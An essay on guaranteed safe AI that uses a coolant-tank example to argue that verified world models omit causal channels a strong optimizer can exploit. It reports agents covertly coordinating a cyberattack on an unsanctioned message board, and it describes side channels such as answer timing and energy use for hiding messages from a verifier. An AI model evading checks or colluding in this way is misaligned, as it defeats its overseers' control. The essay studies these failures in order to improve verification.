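# Harms that reach the world through physical levels a verified model leaves out

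## What a safety proof about the physical world assumes

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when a mathematical proof, or a proved upper limit on the probability of harm, shows that its actions are acceptable. Such a proof applies only to a model, a set of variables and rules that represent the part of the world the system can affect. Engineers choose what the model includes, and they leave out most of physics. Critics doubt that leaving it out is safe when the system is a strong optimizer, meaning that it searches many options for those that score best on a goal.

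Chip designers routinely use formal verification, the mathematical checking of a design against a precise requirement (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to the plan to hold advanced AI to the same standard. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. The paper's argument starts from a weakness of testing, which is that testers who find no dangerous behaviour may have looked in the wrong places.

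ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, grew from the same idea. In its founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job is to work out the real-world consequences of another AI's behaviour and keep that behaviour within agreed limits. (The programme has since shifted its effort towards verification tools and the resilience of society, according to Ammann, in the 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*.)

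### Three components and a tank

Suppose an AI controls the flow of coolant through a jacket around a chemical tank in which a reaction gives off heat. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that a runaway begins when a reaction generates heat faster than the surroundings carry it away, and that the resulting pressure can destroy the tank. The runaway accelerates because heat production rises exponentially with temperature while heat removal rises only linearly, according to a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC).

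A guaranteed safe design for this tank has three parts.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions change its surroundings. Here it has two variables, temperature and pressure, and its main rule is a heat balance:

C · dT/dt = q(T) − k(T − T₀)

T is the temperature of the tank, C its capacity to store heat, q(T) the heat that the reaction releases each second, T₀ the temperature of the coolant, and k the heat that the jacket can remove each second per degree of difference when the coolant runs at full flow. In an invented example, the coolant is at 20 °C, k is 1 kilowatt per degree, and the reaction releases 40 kilowatts at 80 °C, doubling with every 10 degrees above that. At 80 °C the jacket can remove 60 kilowatts, which is more than the reaction releases. The two rates become equal a little above 87 °C, and beyond that temperature the tank keeps heating up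 even with the coolant at full flow.

The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, written in the world model's variables. For the tank, it could require less than a one in 10,000 chance that the pressure exceeds the vessel's limit during a batch. Dalrymple's more ambitious example applies the same threshold to the chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

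The *verifier* is the procedure that proves, relative to the world model, that the system meets the specification, or bounds how far it does. For the tank, the proof is that the controller goes to full coolant flow whenever the temperature reaches 80 °C, and the jacket then removes more heat than the reaction produces, so the temperature must fall. In the model, pressure depends only on temperature, so the pressure also stays within its limit.

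Now let a trace contaminant get into the tank, one that doubles the speed of the reaction. At 80 °C the reaction releases 80 kilowatts against the jacket's 60. The temperature climbs, and every further degree widens the gap. No step of the proof was wrong. But the model's q depends on temperature alone, and in a real tank, as HSE states, the rate of heat generation depends on temperature and on chemical composition. Nor is the case far-fetched: HSE attributes several serious accidents to contamination of stored materials, and names the 1984 Bhopal disaster among them. The path from the contaminant to the burst vessel is an example of an *unmodelled channel*, a real causal path from a system's actions to an outcome that the world model does not represent. (It becomes a path from the AI's own actions if, say, the AI chooses the supplier or the order in which the tank handles different products.)

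Dalrymple and colleagues also define the three parts formally. Their world model is a function m that takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each pair of a controller and a world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range. In the tank example, a state consists only of a temperature and a pressure, so it leaves out the contaminant. A clean tank and a contaminated one at the same temperature and pressure are therefore the same state, and m returns the same set of distributions for both when given the same action.

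None of this is specific to AI. In *Trustworthy AI* (2020), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing writes a traditional proof in the form "M satisfies P", where M is the thing under study and P is the property. If M interacts with its surroundings, verifiers often add a description of the environment, E, to make their assumptions explicit, and prove "E and M together satisfy P". In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee (2015) argues more broadly that any definitive claim about a system, including that it is safe, is really about a model of it. For example, an engineer who calls the tank "stable" is describing an equation that models the tank.

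### Why engineers leave levels out

A *level of description* is a set of variables and laws at one scale. One can describe the tank as molecules that collide and react, as a fluid with currents and uneven concentrations, or as a single vessel with one temperature and one pressure. The single-vessel description is a *macroscale model*, a world model whose variables are large-scale quantities such as position, temperature and voltage.

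The obvious reason to work at that level is that a finer model would be too large to verify. A cubic metre of liquid holds something like 10²⁸ molecules, and no verifier will go through them all. But a finer model can also be worse for the purpose at hand. Lee compares two models of a running computer, the program's source code and the differential equations of its semiconductors. It would be hard to tell from the equations what function the program computes. Lee's other example is the collision of rigid objects, where the detailed physics involves local deformation, damping and sound waves in the material. Engineers know the parameters of those effects so poorly that a much simpler model may predict the outcome just as well or better.

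In guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple wants teams of people to audit the world model, because everything else in the proof depends on it. The model therefore has to be something people can read.

Models that leave out physical detail often work extremely well. Digital logic treats a circuit as a network of zeros and ones and ignores thermal noise, crystal defects and variation between chips, yet Lee notes that real chips perform the same logical function billions of times a second for years without error. The model works because manufacturers design chips to keep the noise from reaching the logic, and it still fails if a chip overheats or a stray particle flips a bit.

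A model can leave something out if it has little effect on the variables in the specification. For example, it can omit the position of any single molecule, which makes no difference to the pressure. Being small, or present only in small amounts, is not enough to justify leaving something out. The contaminant could make up a few parts per million of the tank's contents and still double the heat.

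### Exact models and sound models

Proponents mostly ask for a sound model rather than a more exact one. A model is *exact* to the degree that it pins down what will happen, and *sound* if nothing happens that it rules out. "The tank will reach 71.3 °C" is exact. "The tank will stay below 75 °C" is much less exact, but a proof can rest on it if it is true. The first prediction is useless for safety if a contaminated batch reaches 95 °C, however precise it is. A *sound abstraction* is a coarse model that allows every behaviour the real system can show, when that behaviour is described in the model's coarse variables. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for this.

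Modellers usually get soundness without exactness through *overapproximation*. They use a model that allows more behaviours than can really occur, so that what they prove about the model also holds in reality. In the tank, the modeller could replace the single curve q(T) with a band that allows the reaction to release one to three times the expected heat. The contaminated tank, at twice the expected heat, now falls inside the model, even if the modeller never thought of that contaminant. But the controller has to be more cautious. At 80 °C the reaction could release as much as 120 kilowatts while the jacket can remove only 60, so the verifier rejects the old design. At 60 °C the reaction normally releases 10 kilowatts and at worst 30, while the jacket can remove 40, so a controller that holds the tank there passes, although the reaction runs at a quarter of the speed.

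The factor of three needs supporting evidence. HSE describes laboratory screening tests, on samples of a few milligrams, that can reveal how contaminants affect a material's stability. If some contaminant speeds the reaction up fivefold, the band is too narrow and the model is unsound. The band also covers only heat release, so it would not account for the pressure rise from a contaminant that produced gas without warming the tank.

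*Nondeterminism* is a way to write such allowances down by listing the possible outcomes without giving them probabilities. A probabilistic model of the tank might put contamination at one batch in a thousand. A nondeterministic model includes only the possibilities that a batch is clean or contaminated, and the verifier must then show that the controller copes with both. Lee describes this as a contrast between possibility and likelihood. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism for modelling people, whose behaviour nobody can predict in detail. The model lists a range of things a person might do, and the guarantee has to hold for each of them. A middle course is the *credal set*, a set of probability distributions for which the guarantee must hold in every case. The tank's designers might believe only that contamination strikes somewhere between one batch in 10,000 and one in 100.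 To allow for such ranges, the function m in the formal definition returns a set of distributions rather than a single one.

A model that allows too much, however, leaves nothing useful to prove. If the model lets the tank's contents release any amount of heat at any temperature, no controller passes, and the verifier can approve only an empty tank. A verifier that reports "the probability of a burst is at most 1" is correct, but the report is useless. Both are *vacuous guarantees*, which come from a model so permissive that the verifier either approves no useful action or excludes no harm. Lee gives an example from computing: to allow for stray particles that flip bits in memory, one could assume that the whole memory may change arbitrarily between any two steps of a program, but a model that covers every possible fault in this way is worthless.

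Milder versions of the problem occur in real projects. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) verifies a cruise control for every input that its decision-making software could receive, including reports that the driver is braking and accelerating at once. It is debatable whether this counts as an overapproximation, since a faulty sensor might send such a report, but the extra cases enlarged the search. Seshia and colleagues see a more serious problem for a car in rush-hour traffic. They write that overapproximate models work for device drivers because the boundary between a device driver and its environment is well defined, but that for the car it may be impossible to list the variables that matter. Even if one could list them, they argue, the overapproximation would probably raise so many false alarms that the verification would be useless in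 practice.

### What the definition demands

Dalrymple and colleagues set three conditions for a guaranteed safe AI system. The specification must encode the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally decided by collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee relative to the world model. The third condition, which concerns missing physics, is that the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should overapproximate them conservatively if feasible.

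This is a strong demand, and what it requires depends mostly on which effects are "relevant". According to the paper, a world model need not be a complete model of the world, and the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. A model of the tank can omit the colour of its paint but must include the contaminant, which affects the pressure. The two-variable model therefore fails the definition, even though the proof about it is valid. The verifier will not detect this failure because it checks only the model, and whether the model covers every relevant effect depends on the tank itself. The paper requires overapproximation only "if feasible".

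How fully a designer can meet the demand depends on where the world model comes from. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of obtaining one by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. The right-hand column applies their scale to the tank.

| Level | World model | How the contaminant can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions sit implicitly in the training data and the implementation | Nobody wrote the assumption down, so nobody can check it |
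| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The training data came from clean batches |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against human-made models | The human-made models omit it too |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts did not think of it |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | The assumptions about the tank's starting contents exclude it |
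| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | It cannot, but hardly any claim about the tank holds in every possible world |

Levels 0 to 3 face the problem in full, because the case for the model at each level rests on data or human judgement, and both can miss the same thing. At Level 1, people also cannot read the model. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that modern learned models predict well but often leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and causal dependencies. To narrow that gap, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that are open to formal analysis, and cites work in which the error introduced by abstraction is measurable. Measuring that error would help with the tank as long as the measurements included contaminated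 batches.

At Level 4, however, an attempt to prove that the two-variable model is a sound abstraction of chemistry would fail, because chemistry allows a contaminated tank to overheat at a temperature where the model forbids it. The attempt would reveal the missing channel. But physical law does not determine what is in the tank at the start. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about poisons. Even a perfect model of physical dynamics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Such facts have to come from observation, with generous allowance for error. Level 4 models are also hard to build. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research direction and says that they "remain challenging to construct".

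Level 5 avoids the problem by giving up the model, but a proof can then establish almost nothing one would want to know about the tank. It can still show that the controller never sends the coolant valve a command outside its range, whatever the sensors report, but not that the tank will hold, because in some possible world it bursts. Dalrymple accepts that a specification that mentions only a system's inputs and outputs cannot express any physical kind of safety.

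The paper is less convincing when it places models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. As the levels are worded, a hand-written tank model with no proof tying it to chemistry belongs at Level 3 at best. A single design can also mix levels, as Dalrymple and colleagues expect, with strong models of the engineered parts and weaker ones of the people around them. A plant might have a rigorous model of its valves and sensors, an expert-audited model of the reaction, and only a list of possibilities for what the staff might pour in.

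## The objection: a proof says nothing about channels its model leaves out

Once engineers know about the contaminant, they can fix the tank's model by adding a variable for it or by widening the range the model allows for heat release. Critics of guaranteed safe AI worry about channels nobody has thought of, and about controllers that compare far more plans than any engineer could. Their objection has the following steps.

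1. A safety proof establishes that a system's actions meet the specification in the world model. It establishes nothing further about the world.
2. Any world model simple enough to verify omits some real causal paths, and nobody has a complete list of the omissions.
3. Through those paths, some plans that the verifier approves cause harm that the authors of the specification wanted to prevent.
4. For some of the goals that people will give to AI systems, some of those harmful plans score higher than any harmless one.
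5. A strong optimizer tends to find the plans that score highest.
6. Therefore a valid proof is not, by itself, a good reason to believe that a strong optimizer's actions will be safe.

The argument applies even to a good model. The two-variable tank model might be adequate for decades under a controller that follows a fixed routine. But the same omissions become more dangerous as the search gets stronger, for the reasons given in steps 4 and 5. The conclusion also allows for a proof backed by separate evidence that the omitted paths are harmless.

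Proponents accept the first step. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) grants that the guarantees concern a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. But some advocates have written as if this were false. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) disputes a claim by Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Dickson answers that proofs will apply at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world.

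Dickson's example is the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that internal bugs would not make its software fail. The proof did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit in the computer that ran the software. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

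In support of the second step, Dickson argues that the gravest AI threats are too complex to model and that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A Google team's 2024 map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also expects that AI able to overcome these obstacles will arrive too late, and doubts that an outsider could confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

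The cell and brain map examples are evidence against exact models more than against sound ones. Proving that the tank stays below 75 °C doesn't require an inventory of its molecules. Dickson also interprets proponents as promising a failure rate of zero, and Ammann replies that a guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of failure. But a limit of one burst in 10,000 batches can be as wrong as a promise of no bursts if the model omits the contaminant.

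Two mathematical results concern a different limit. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify some sufficiently complex behaviours that comply with the rules. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict, for every AI agent with access to a general-purpose computer, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. A verifier can handle both limits by refusing any action it cannot prove safe, though it will then refuse some harmless actions too. This does not help with the contaminated tank, where the verifier approves something harmful.

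### Three gaps between the model and the world

In the simplest case, the model has no variable for what is harmed. Suppose the controller keeps the tank's pressure down by venting vapour, and the vapour makes people downwind ill. The model's predictions about temperature and pressure may all be correct, but it has no variable for air quality, so nobody could have written a clause about it in the specification.

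Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete, which would mean that designers can improve a specification but never complete it. Franco and Gershenson similarly object that guaranteed safe AI can ensure safety only if its designers can first specify the danger. Young proposes enforcing limits physically, whatever state the software is in. That would protect against faulty software, but someone would still have to decide which physical quantities to limit.

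A model can also include the harmed quantity but omit a causal path to it. The specification then forbids the harm, but the model wrongly predicts that the harm will not happen. The model of the contaminated tank, for example, includes pressure as a variable but does not connect it to the contaminant.

A commenter on Dickson's essay, who favours programs that carry proofs of their own behaviour, thinks it feasible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. The commenter contrasts this with proving that a program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, asking "How would you specify that?" and calling the task "proving a negative in the worst possible way". Forbidding the program to affect any other machine would rule out most useful programs. Verifying the server would remove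 the bug, but the proof about the program would then rely on somebody having verified every server the program can reach. Software is also the easy case, because people can in principle know the state of a computer down to the last bit.

Franco and Gershenson prove a small theorem with the same structure. One agent sends a number and stops. Another runs a dangerous program if it receives that number and otherwise does nothing. Each agent is safe on every input when it is alone, but the pair is unsafe. A verifier that models each agent separately leaves out the message between them.

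Some designers disclose such omissions. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a method that checks an AI agent's actions at a boundary between the agent and the outside world. Its guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through that boundary. Its formal model leaves out timing, hardware behaviour and side channels, which are unintended routes by which information leaks from a system. The paper calls this "a standard limitation of all formal verification".

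An idea in Ammann's reply to critics has the same limitation. To stop an untrusted AI from hiding messages in its answers, one could accept an answer only with a proof that it is the unique correct solution. The AI could then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter pointed out that the AI could also send information by varying how quickly it answers or how much energy it uses. Releasing every answer after a fixed delay would close the timing channel, but someone would have to identify that channel first.

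Even when the model includes all the variables and paths, the system may push the world outside the range where the model is accurate. The tank's formula for heat removal, k(T − T₀), assumes that the coolant is liquid. If the jacket wall gets hot enough, the coolant can boil and form an insulating layer of vapour, which reduces heat removal just when the tank needs more of it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a proof based on the best theories of physics supports confidence only if the specification also requires the system to stay within the domains where those theories are known to be accurate. For the tank, a matching clause would keep the wall below the temperature at which the coolant boils. The clause works if the designers know where the boundary lies and the model correctly predicts when the tank will cross it. A contaminant missing from the model could cause the tank to cross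 the boundary even though the proof had ruled this out.

Another commenter on Dickson's essay doubts that there is a right level of description for a proof, and discusses the container ship that lost power in 2024 and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Proving that the ship would keep its power is hopeless at the level of basic physics but trivial on a circuit diagram, because "power sources on circuit diagrams do not experience failures". The commenter concludes that "there's no obviously-correct model granularity", and that a proof could at most show that a modelled power supply withstands a list of modelled threats. A proponent answered that nobody can prevent physical failures altogether, but that engineers can limit their probability and the damage they do. That answer is fair for wear and accident, where past failures are a guide to future ones.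 It is harder to apply when the system's own choices determine how often the rare conditions occur.

### What a search does to small errors

Dalrymple and colleagues put a number on the risk that the model is wrong. Let ε be a probability such that, at each of n steps, the model is wrong with probability at most ε. If a policy, meaning the rule by which the system chooses its actions, provably meets the specification in the model, then it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

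(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.00001 and n = 1,000, the result is 0.990, so a model that errs at most once in 100,000 steps supports 99% confidence over 1,000 steps.

The formula multiplies n factors, each the probability that the model is right at one step, given that it was right at every earlier step. The errors need not be independent, but each factor must be at least 1 − ε in whatever state the policy has brought about by then, not just on average over typical states.

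Suppose engineers compare the tank model with the real plant in 100,000 randomly chosen states and find one error. If the controller visits states about as randomly as the tests did, 0.00001 is a reasonable estimate of ε. If its choices take it to misjudged states a hundred times as often, the chance of error at each step is 0.001, and the guarantee over a thousand steps falls from 99% to 37%. If it steers straight into a misjudged state, the chance of error at that step is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero. The model is the same in all three cases. (These are lower limits. A model can be wrong without anyone coming to harm.)

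Franco and Gershenson make the same point with an extreme case. They construct an agent that steps through every possible state of its memory and is dangerous in exactly one. That state is a tiny fraction of the total, but the agent is certain to reach it if it runs long enough. They conclude that counting dangerous states is a poor way to measure safety. They consider averaging over the inputs people are likely to supply somewhat better, but useless against someone who chooses inputs maliciously. For dangers without intent, they suggest limiting the chance of a dangerous action at each step given that none has occurred so far, which has the same form as the factors in (1 − ε)ⁿ. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) likewise concludes from a survey of the literature that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety for models learned from data.

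The effect is even stronger when the system compares whole plans. Suppose the verifier has approved a million plans, and 100 of them meet the specification in the model but cause harm in the world. A system that picks a plan at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. But if those 100 plans serve the system's goal best, a system that compares all million will almost surely pick one of them. The risk from weaker optimizers, which draw some plans at random and keep the best, falls between these two.

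| Plans compared | Chance that the chosen plan is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

All of this holds only if the harmful plans score well. If they score no better or worse than the others on average, searching harder adds no danger, and the chance stays at one in 10,000. So the objection depends heavily on its fourth step, which critics seldom argue for in detail.

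One argument for the objection is that precautions usually add time or expense, such as a slower reaction or purer materials. Suppose 10,000 plans save money by skipping a precaution that matters, and the verifier rejects the 9,900 whose harm shows up in the model. The remaining 100 cause harm through channels the model leaves out, and they no longer compete with the other shortcuts, so the optimizer still picks a harmful plan.

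None of this requires hostile intent. Suppose the AI that runs the tank also chooses its suppliers, and its goal is to complete as many batches a day as possible. One supplier's material contains a trace of metal that speeds up the reaction. The plant's records show that batches made with it finish sooner, so the AI orders more, until one day the reaction releases heat faster than the jacket can remove it. The AI need not know that the metal exists. It only has to prefer short batches, and the gap in the model happens to serve that preference. (Intent would make matters worse, as with an engineer who follows every design rule for a bridge and wants it to fall.)

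Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in safety specifications, which they call Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A proxy for harm may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking harm once a system optimizes against it. They infer that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system is a strong optimizer. The objection applies the same reasoning to the world model.

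Some evidence suggests that present AI systems find routes their operators did not plan for. Franco and Gershenson discuss a hacking incident in which one agent opened an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and many used it to coordinate a cyberattack, although they recognised that this was outside their task. The route was digital, and no proof had ruled it out. The incident therefore supports the fifth step of the objection, but it does not show that a physical model would fail in the same way.

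Ammann narrows the dispute by saying that the approach is not meant for AI systems able to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This excludes the most exotic channels, but not the trace of metal, which acts through ordinary chemistry that the tank's modellers happened to leave out.

### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, puts the objection as a charge of displacement: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library and likes formal verification, would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. (The talk also argues that the weights of a large neural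 network are too complex to verify. Ammann agrees, and answers that guaranteed safe AI does not try to verify them.)

Moving a problem can still be progress, because people can read a heat balance and argue about it, which they cannot do with billions of weights. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar reply to the wider worry that the world is too complex to model. They write that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. If nobody can build a model good enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either.

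This is a good answer to anyone who would replace proofs with testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening. That record stops being good evidence of a low failure rate if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Threat modelling is no better, since it covers only the threats that somebody thinks of.

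But the reply compares proof with other methods, while the objection is about how far to trust a proof. If a proof puts the chance of a burst at one in 10,000 and a path left out of the model makes the real chance one in ten, the proof's figure is wrong, however weak testing is.

A model also leaves some of its assumptions unstated. An auditor of the tank model can read the rule that heat release depends on temperature. But the model assumes that nothing else affects heat release and doesn't list what this excludes, so the auditor has to get the idea of a contaminant from outside the model.

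A trial on the real tank includes all of its chemistry, known and unknown, but only under the conditions of the trial, while a proof covers every condition in the model but only the chemistry the model includes. That is a reason to use both, and Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both favour a portfolio of methods. Ammann also grants that a full solution to alignment, the problem of giving an AI the right goals, would be an exception to the claim that other approaches need equally contentious assumptions. Even then, an AI that cared about the workers would have to know about the metal in the tank to protect them.

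Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that carries out complicated plans with high reliability. Such an AI must be able to predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This has some force against the claim that the world is too chaotic to model. But a planner needs to predict only the path it intends to take, whereas a verifier has to account for every path that could end in harm. The AI might also have the accurate model while the verifier still works from the coarse one. And the argument doesn't apply to the AI that chose the supplier, because it had no complicated plan.

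The remaining question is whether anyone can build a model that covers the omitted paths and still approves useful actions. A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, called the claim that this is feasible "risible" and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

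## First reply: let the model allow for what it does not know

The main technical answer to the objection is that a world model can leave out a whole level of physics and still support a guarantee, as long as it allows every large-scale effect the missing level could have. The tank's model, for example, must allow that the tank might heat up at 80 °C instead of cooling down. A controller that is safe in a model this permissive is safe whatever the chemistry turns out to be.

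### The formal condition

Dalrymple and colleagues give the condition for a sound abstraction in a footnote. With a semicolon for "and then", it reads

f ; a ⪯ a ; g

- *f* is the real dynamics. It takes a fine state, meaning a full description of the system at the lower level, and returns a probability distribution over the next fine state.
- *a* is the abstraction relation, which links each fine state to the coarse states that describe it.
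- *g* is the coarse dynamics, the model's prediction of what follows from a coarse state.
- ⪯ means "is covered by".

On the left, the real system acts and someone then describes the result in coarse terms. On the right, someone describes the starting state in coarse terms and the model then predicts. The model is sound if, from every fine state, it allows everything that can turn up on the left. (In the footnote, g returns a single distribution. To list several outcomes without weighing them, g has to return a set of distributions, as the world model in the paper's formal definition does.)

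We can try this on the tank by adding one hidden bit that the coarse model leaves out, which records whether the batch is clean or contaminated. A contaminated batch releases heat twice as fast. A fine state consists of the temperature and the bit, and the map a drops the bit, leaving the temperature as the coarse state. The tank starts at 80 °C with the coolant at full flow. The operator can choose a full feed of reactant or a half feed, which releases half the heat.

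| Feed | Hidden bit | Heat released | Heat the jacket can remove | What happens to the temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Clean | 40 kW | 60 kW | Falls |
| Full | Contaminated | 80 kW | 60 kW | Rises |
| Half | Clean | 20 kW | 60 kW | Falls |
| Half | Contaminated | 40 kW | 60 kW | Falls |

A model that predicts only "falls" at full feed is unsound. From the contaminated state, acting and then abstracting gives "rises", but abstracting and then acting gives only "falls". A model that predicts "falls or rises" is sound, but the verifier cannot use it to prove that the tank is safe at full feed, because overheating is possible in the model. At half feed, the temperature falls whether or not the batch is contaminated, so a model that predicts only "falls" is sound and the verifier can prove that the tank is safe. Nobody has to find out which batches are contaminated, but the plant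 makes half as much per batch.

The phrase "from every fine state" is the main answer to the objection. A strong search was dangerous because it could steer towards the rare states that the model gets wrong. A sound model gets no state wrong in that sense, so a harder search has no such states to find.

Testing on random samples gives no such protection. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows this for game models that language models write as code. In one game, random play reaches a certain region with probability (1/2)²ᵀ, where T is a parameter of the game. For T = 10 that is about one in a million, so a random test will almost certainly miss an error there, but optimal play reaches the region every time. The paper recommends checking the model on the positions that a search visits.

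Soundness concerns only the coarse variables. So this reply can deal with a missing causal path or a formula that fails outside its range, but not with a harm that the model has no variable for, such as illness from the vented vapour.

### Between one probability and the bare worst case

Halving the feed is a crude remedy. The plant could instead keep the full feed and screen each batch for contamination. The specification requires the chance of a burst to be less than one in 10,000 per batch, and any contaminated batch the test misses will burst the tank.

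Suppose the designers use a single probability and guess that one batch in 1,000 is contaminated. A test that catches 95% of bad batches then leaves a risk of 0.5 in 10,000, which is below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the plant passes. But if the true rate is one in 100, the risk is 5 in 10,000, five times the limit, and the proof that relied on the guess is wrong.

The designers could list what is possible without guessing how likely each possibility is. A batch may be contaminated and the test may miss it, so the model allows a burst unless the test is perfect. Physics also allows, in principle, the random motion of molecules to gather much of the tank's heat in one spot. The probability is extremely small, but a model without probabilities can't represent that, so nothing could be approved if the model included this event.

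A credal set avoids both problems. The designers' earlier range put contamination between one batch in 10,000 and one in 100. The 95% test fails because, at the worst rate, it lets through 5 contaminated batches in every 10,000, while a test that catches 99.5% lets through only 0.5 and passes. The freak gathering of heat keeps its tiny probability and doesn't undermine the proof.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, also require a credal set to be closed and convex. "Closed" means that the set includes its own edges. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. They score an action x by its worst expected reward:

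v(x) = min E[r(x, y)], over all distributions of the outcome y in the set

Here r(x, y) is the reward when action x leads to outcome y, and E is the average under one distribution. The best action is the one with the highest v(x). Adding averages of the distributions to the set never changes v(x), because the average of two expected rewards cannot be lower than the lower of the two.

Sets of distributions also help when designers know how often each safeguard fails but not whether the failures are independent. Suppose the screening test misses one bad batch in 100 and a relief valve sticks one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen together once in 10,000. But a gummy contaminant might both escape the test and clog the valve, and the two could then fail together as often as once in 100. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) computes such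 bounds for software agents. Its method searches all the joint distributions that fit the known limits on individual facts and reports the highest probability of an unsafe state.

### The hope that some model in the set shows the harm

Dalrymple, who posts online as davidad, built a whole plan for safe AI around such sets. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad proposed that people and AI tools write a world model which people can understand as well as they understand existing science, and which stands for a large class of models at once. (The ARIA programme thesis has largely replaced this early draft.)

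A commenter on the post summarised part of the plan using the example of putting two strawberries that are identical cell by cell, but not molecule by molecule, on a plate. People first build a model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They then interpret it conservatively, as a convex set of models "that hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". Finally, an untrusted AI looks for a policy with a proof that, in every model in the set, the policy very probably puts the strawberries on the plate and has no other large-scale effect.

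The plan rests on the hope that, for any harmful policy, at least one model in the set represents the harm in its high-level variables. The policy then fails in that model, so nobody can prove the theorem about it. No single model has to be right about everything, because different policies can fail in different models. In the tank example, the policy of buying from the supplier with the trace metal fails if even one model connects the metal to heat release. The commenter's summary adds a second hope, that the models stay probabilistic enough for useful policies to pass even if those policies would not survive the literal worst case of thermal motion.

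Convexity does not help with a channel nobody thought of. If every model the designers put in assigns zero probability to a burst, so does every average of those models. At least one model has to include the channel or be loose enough to cover it by accident.

The commenter, who was explaining the plan and not defending it, acknowledged the difficulty of making the set tight enough to admit useful policies and loose enough to stop harmful ones, writing that this "is where a bunch of the work is being done". The commenter had told davidad that if this works at all, it should also work in a toy problem where the only policies that satisfy the theorem optimize in some new and milder way. According to the commenter, davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on a to-do list.

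About two years after the plan appeared, a sympathetic reviewer still named the lack of prototypes as the main worry about it. (According to Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, davidad has since become far less worried about existential risk from AI, because current models seem to be picking up a natural concept of the good. But the interest in these methods has lasted: Kosoy and Pathak cite an introduction to imprecise beliefs that davidad published in July 2026.)

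### Small examples built since

Some small examples now exist, though none of those below does everything the commenter asked for.

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, with extra bookkeeping that keeps decisions consistent as observations come in. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. It picks the action with the best worst-case expected value.

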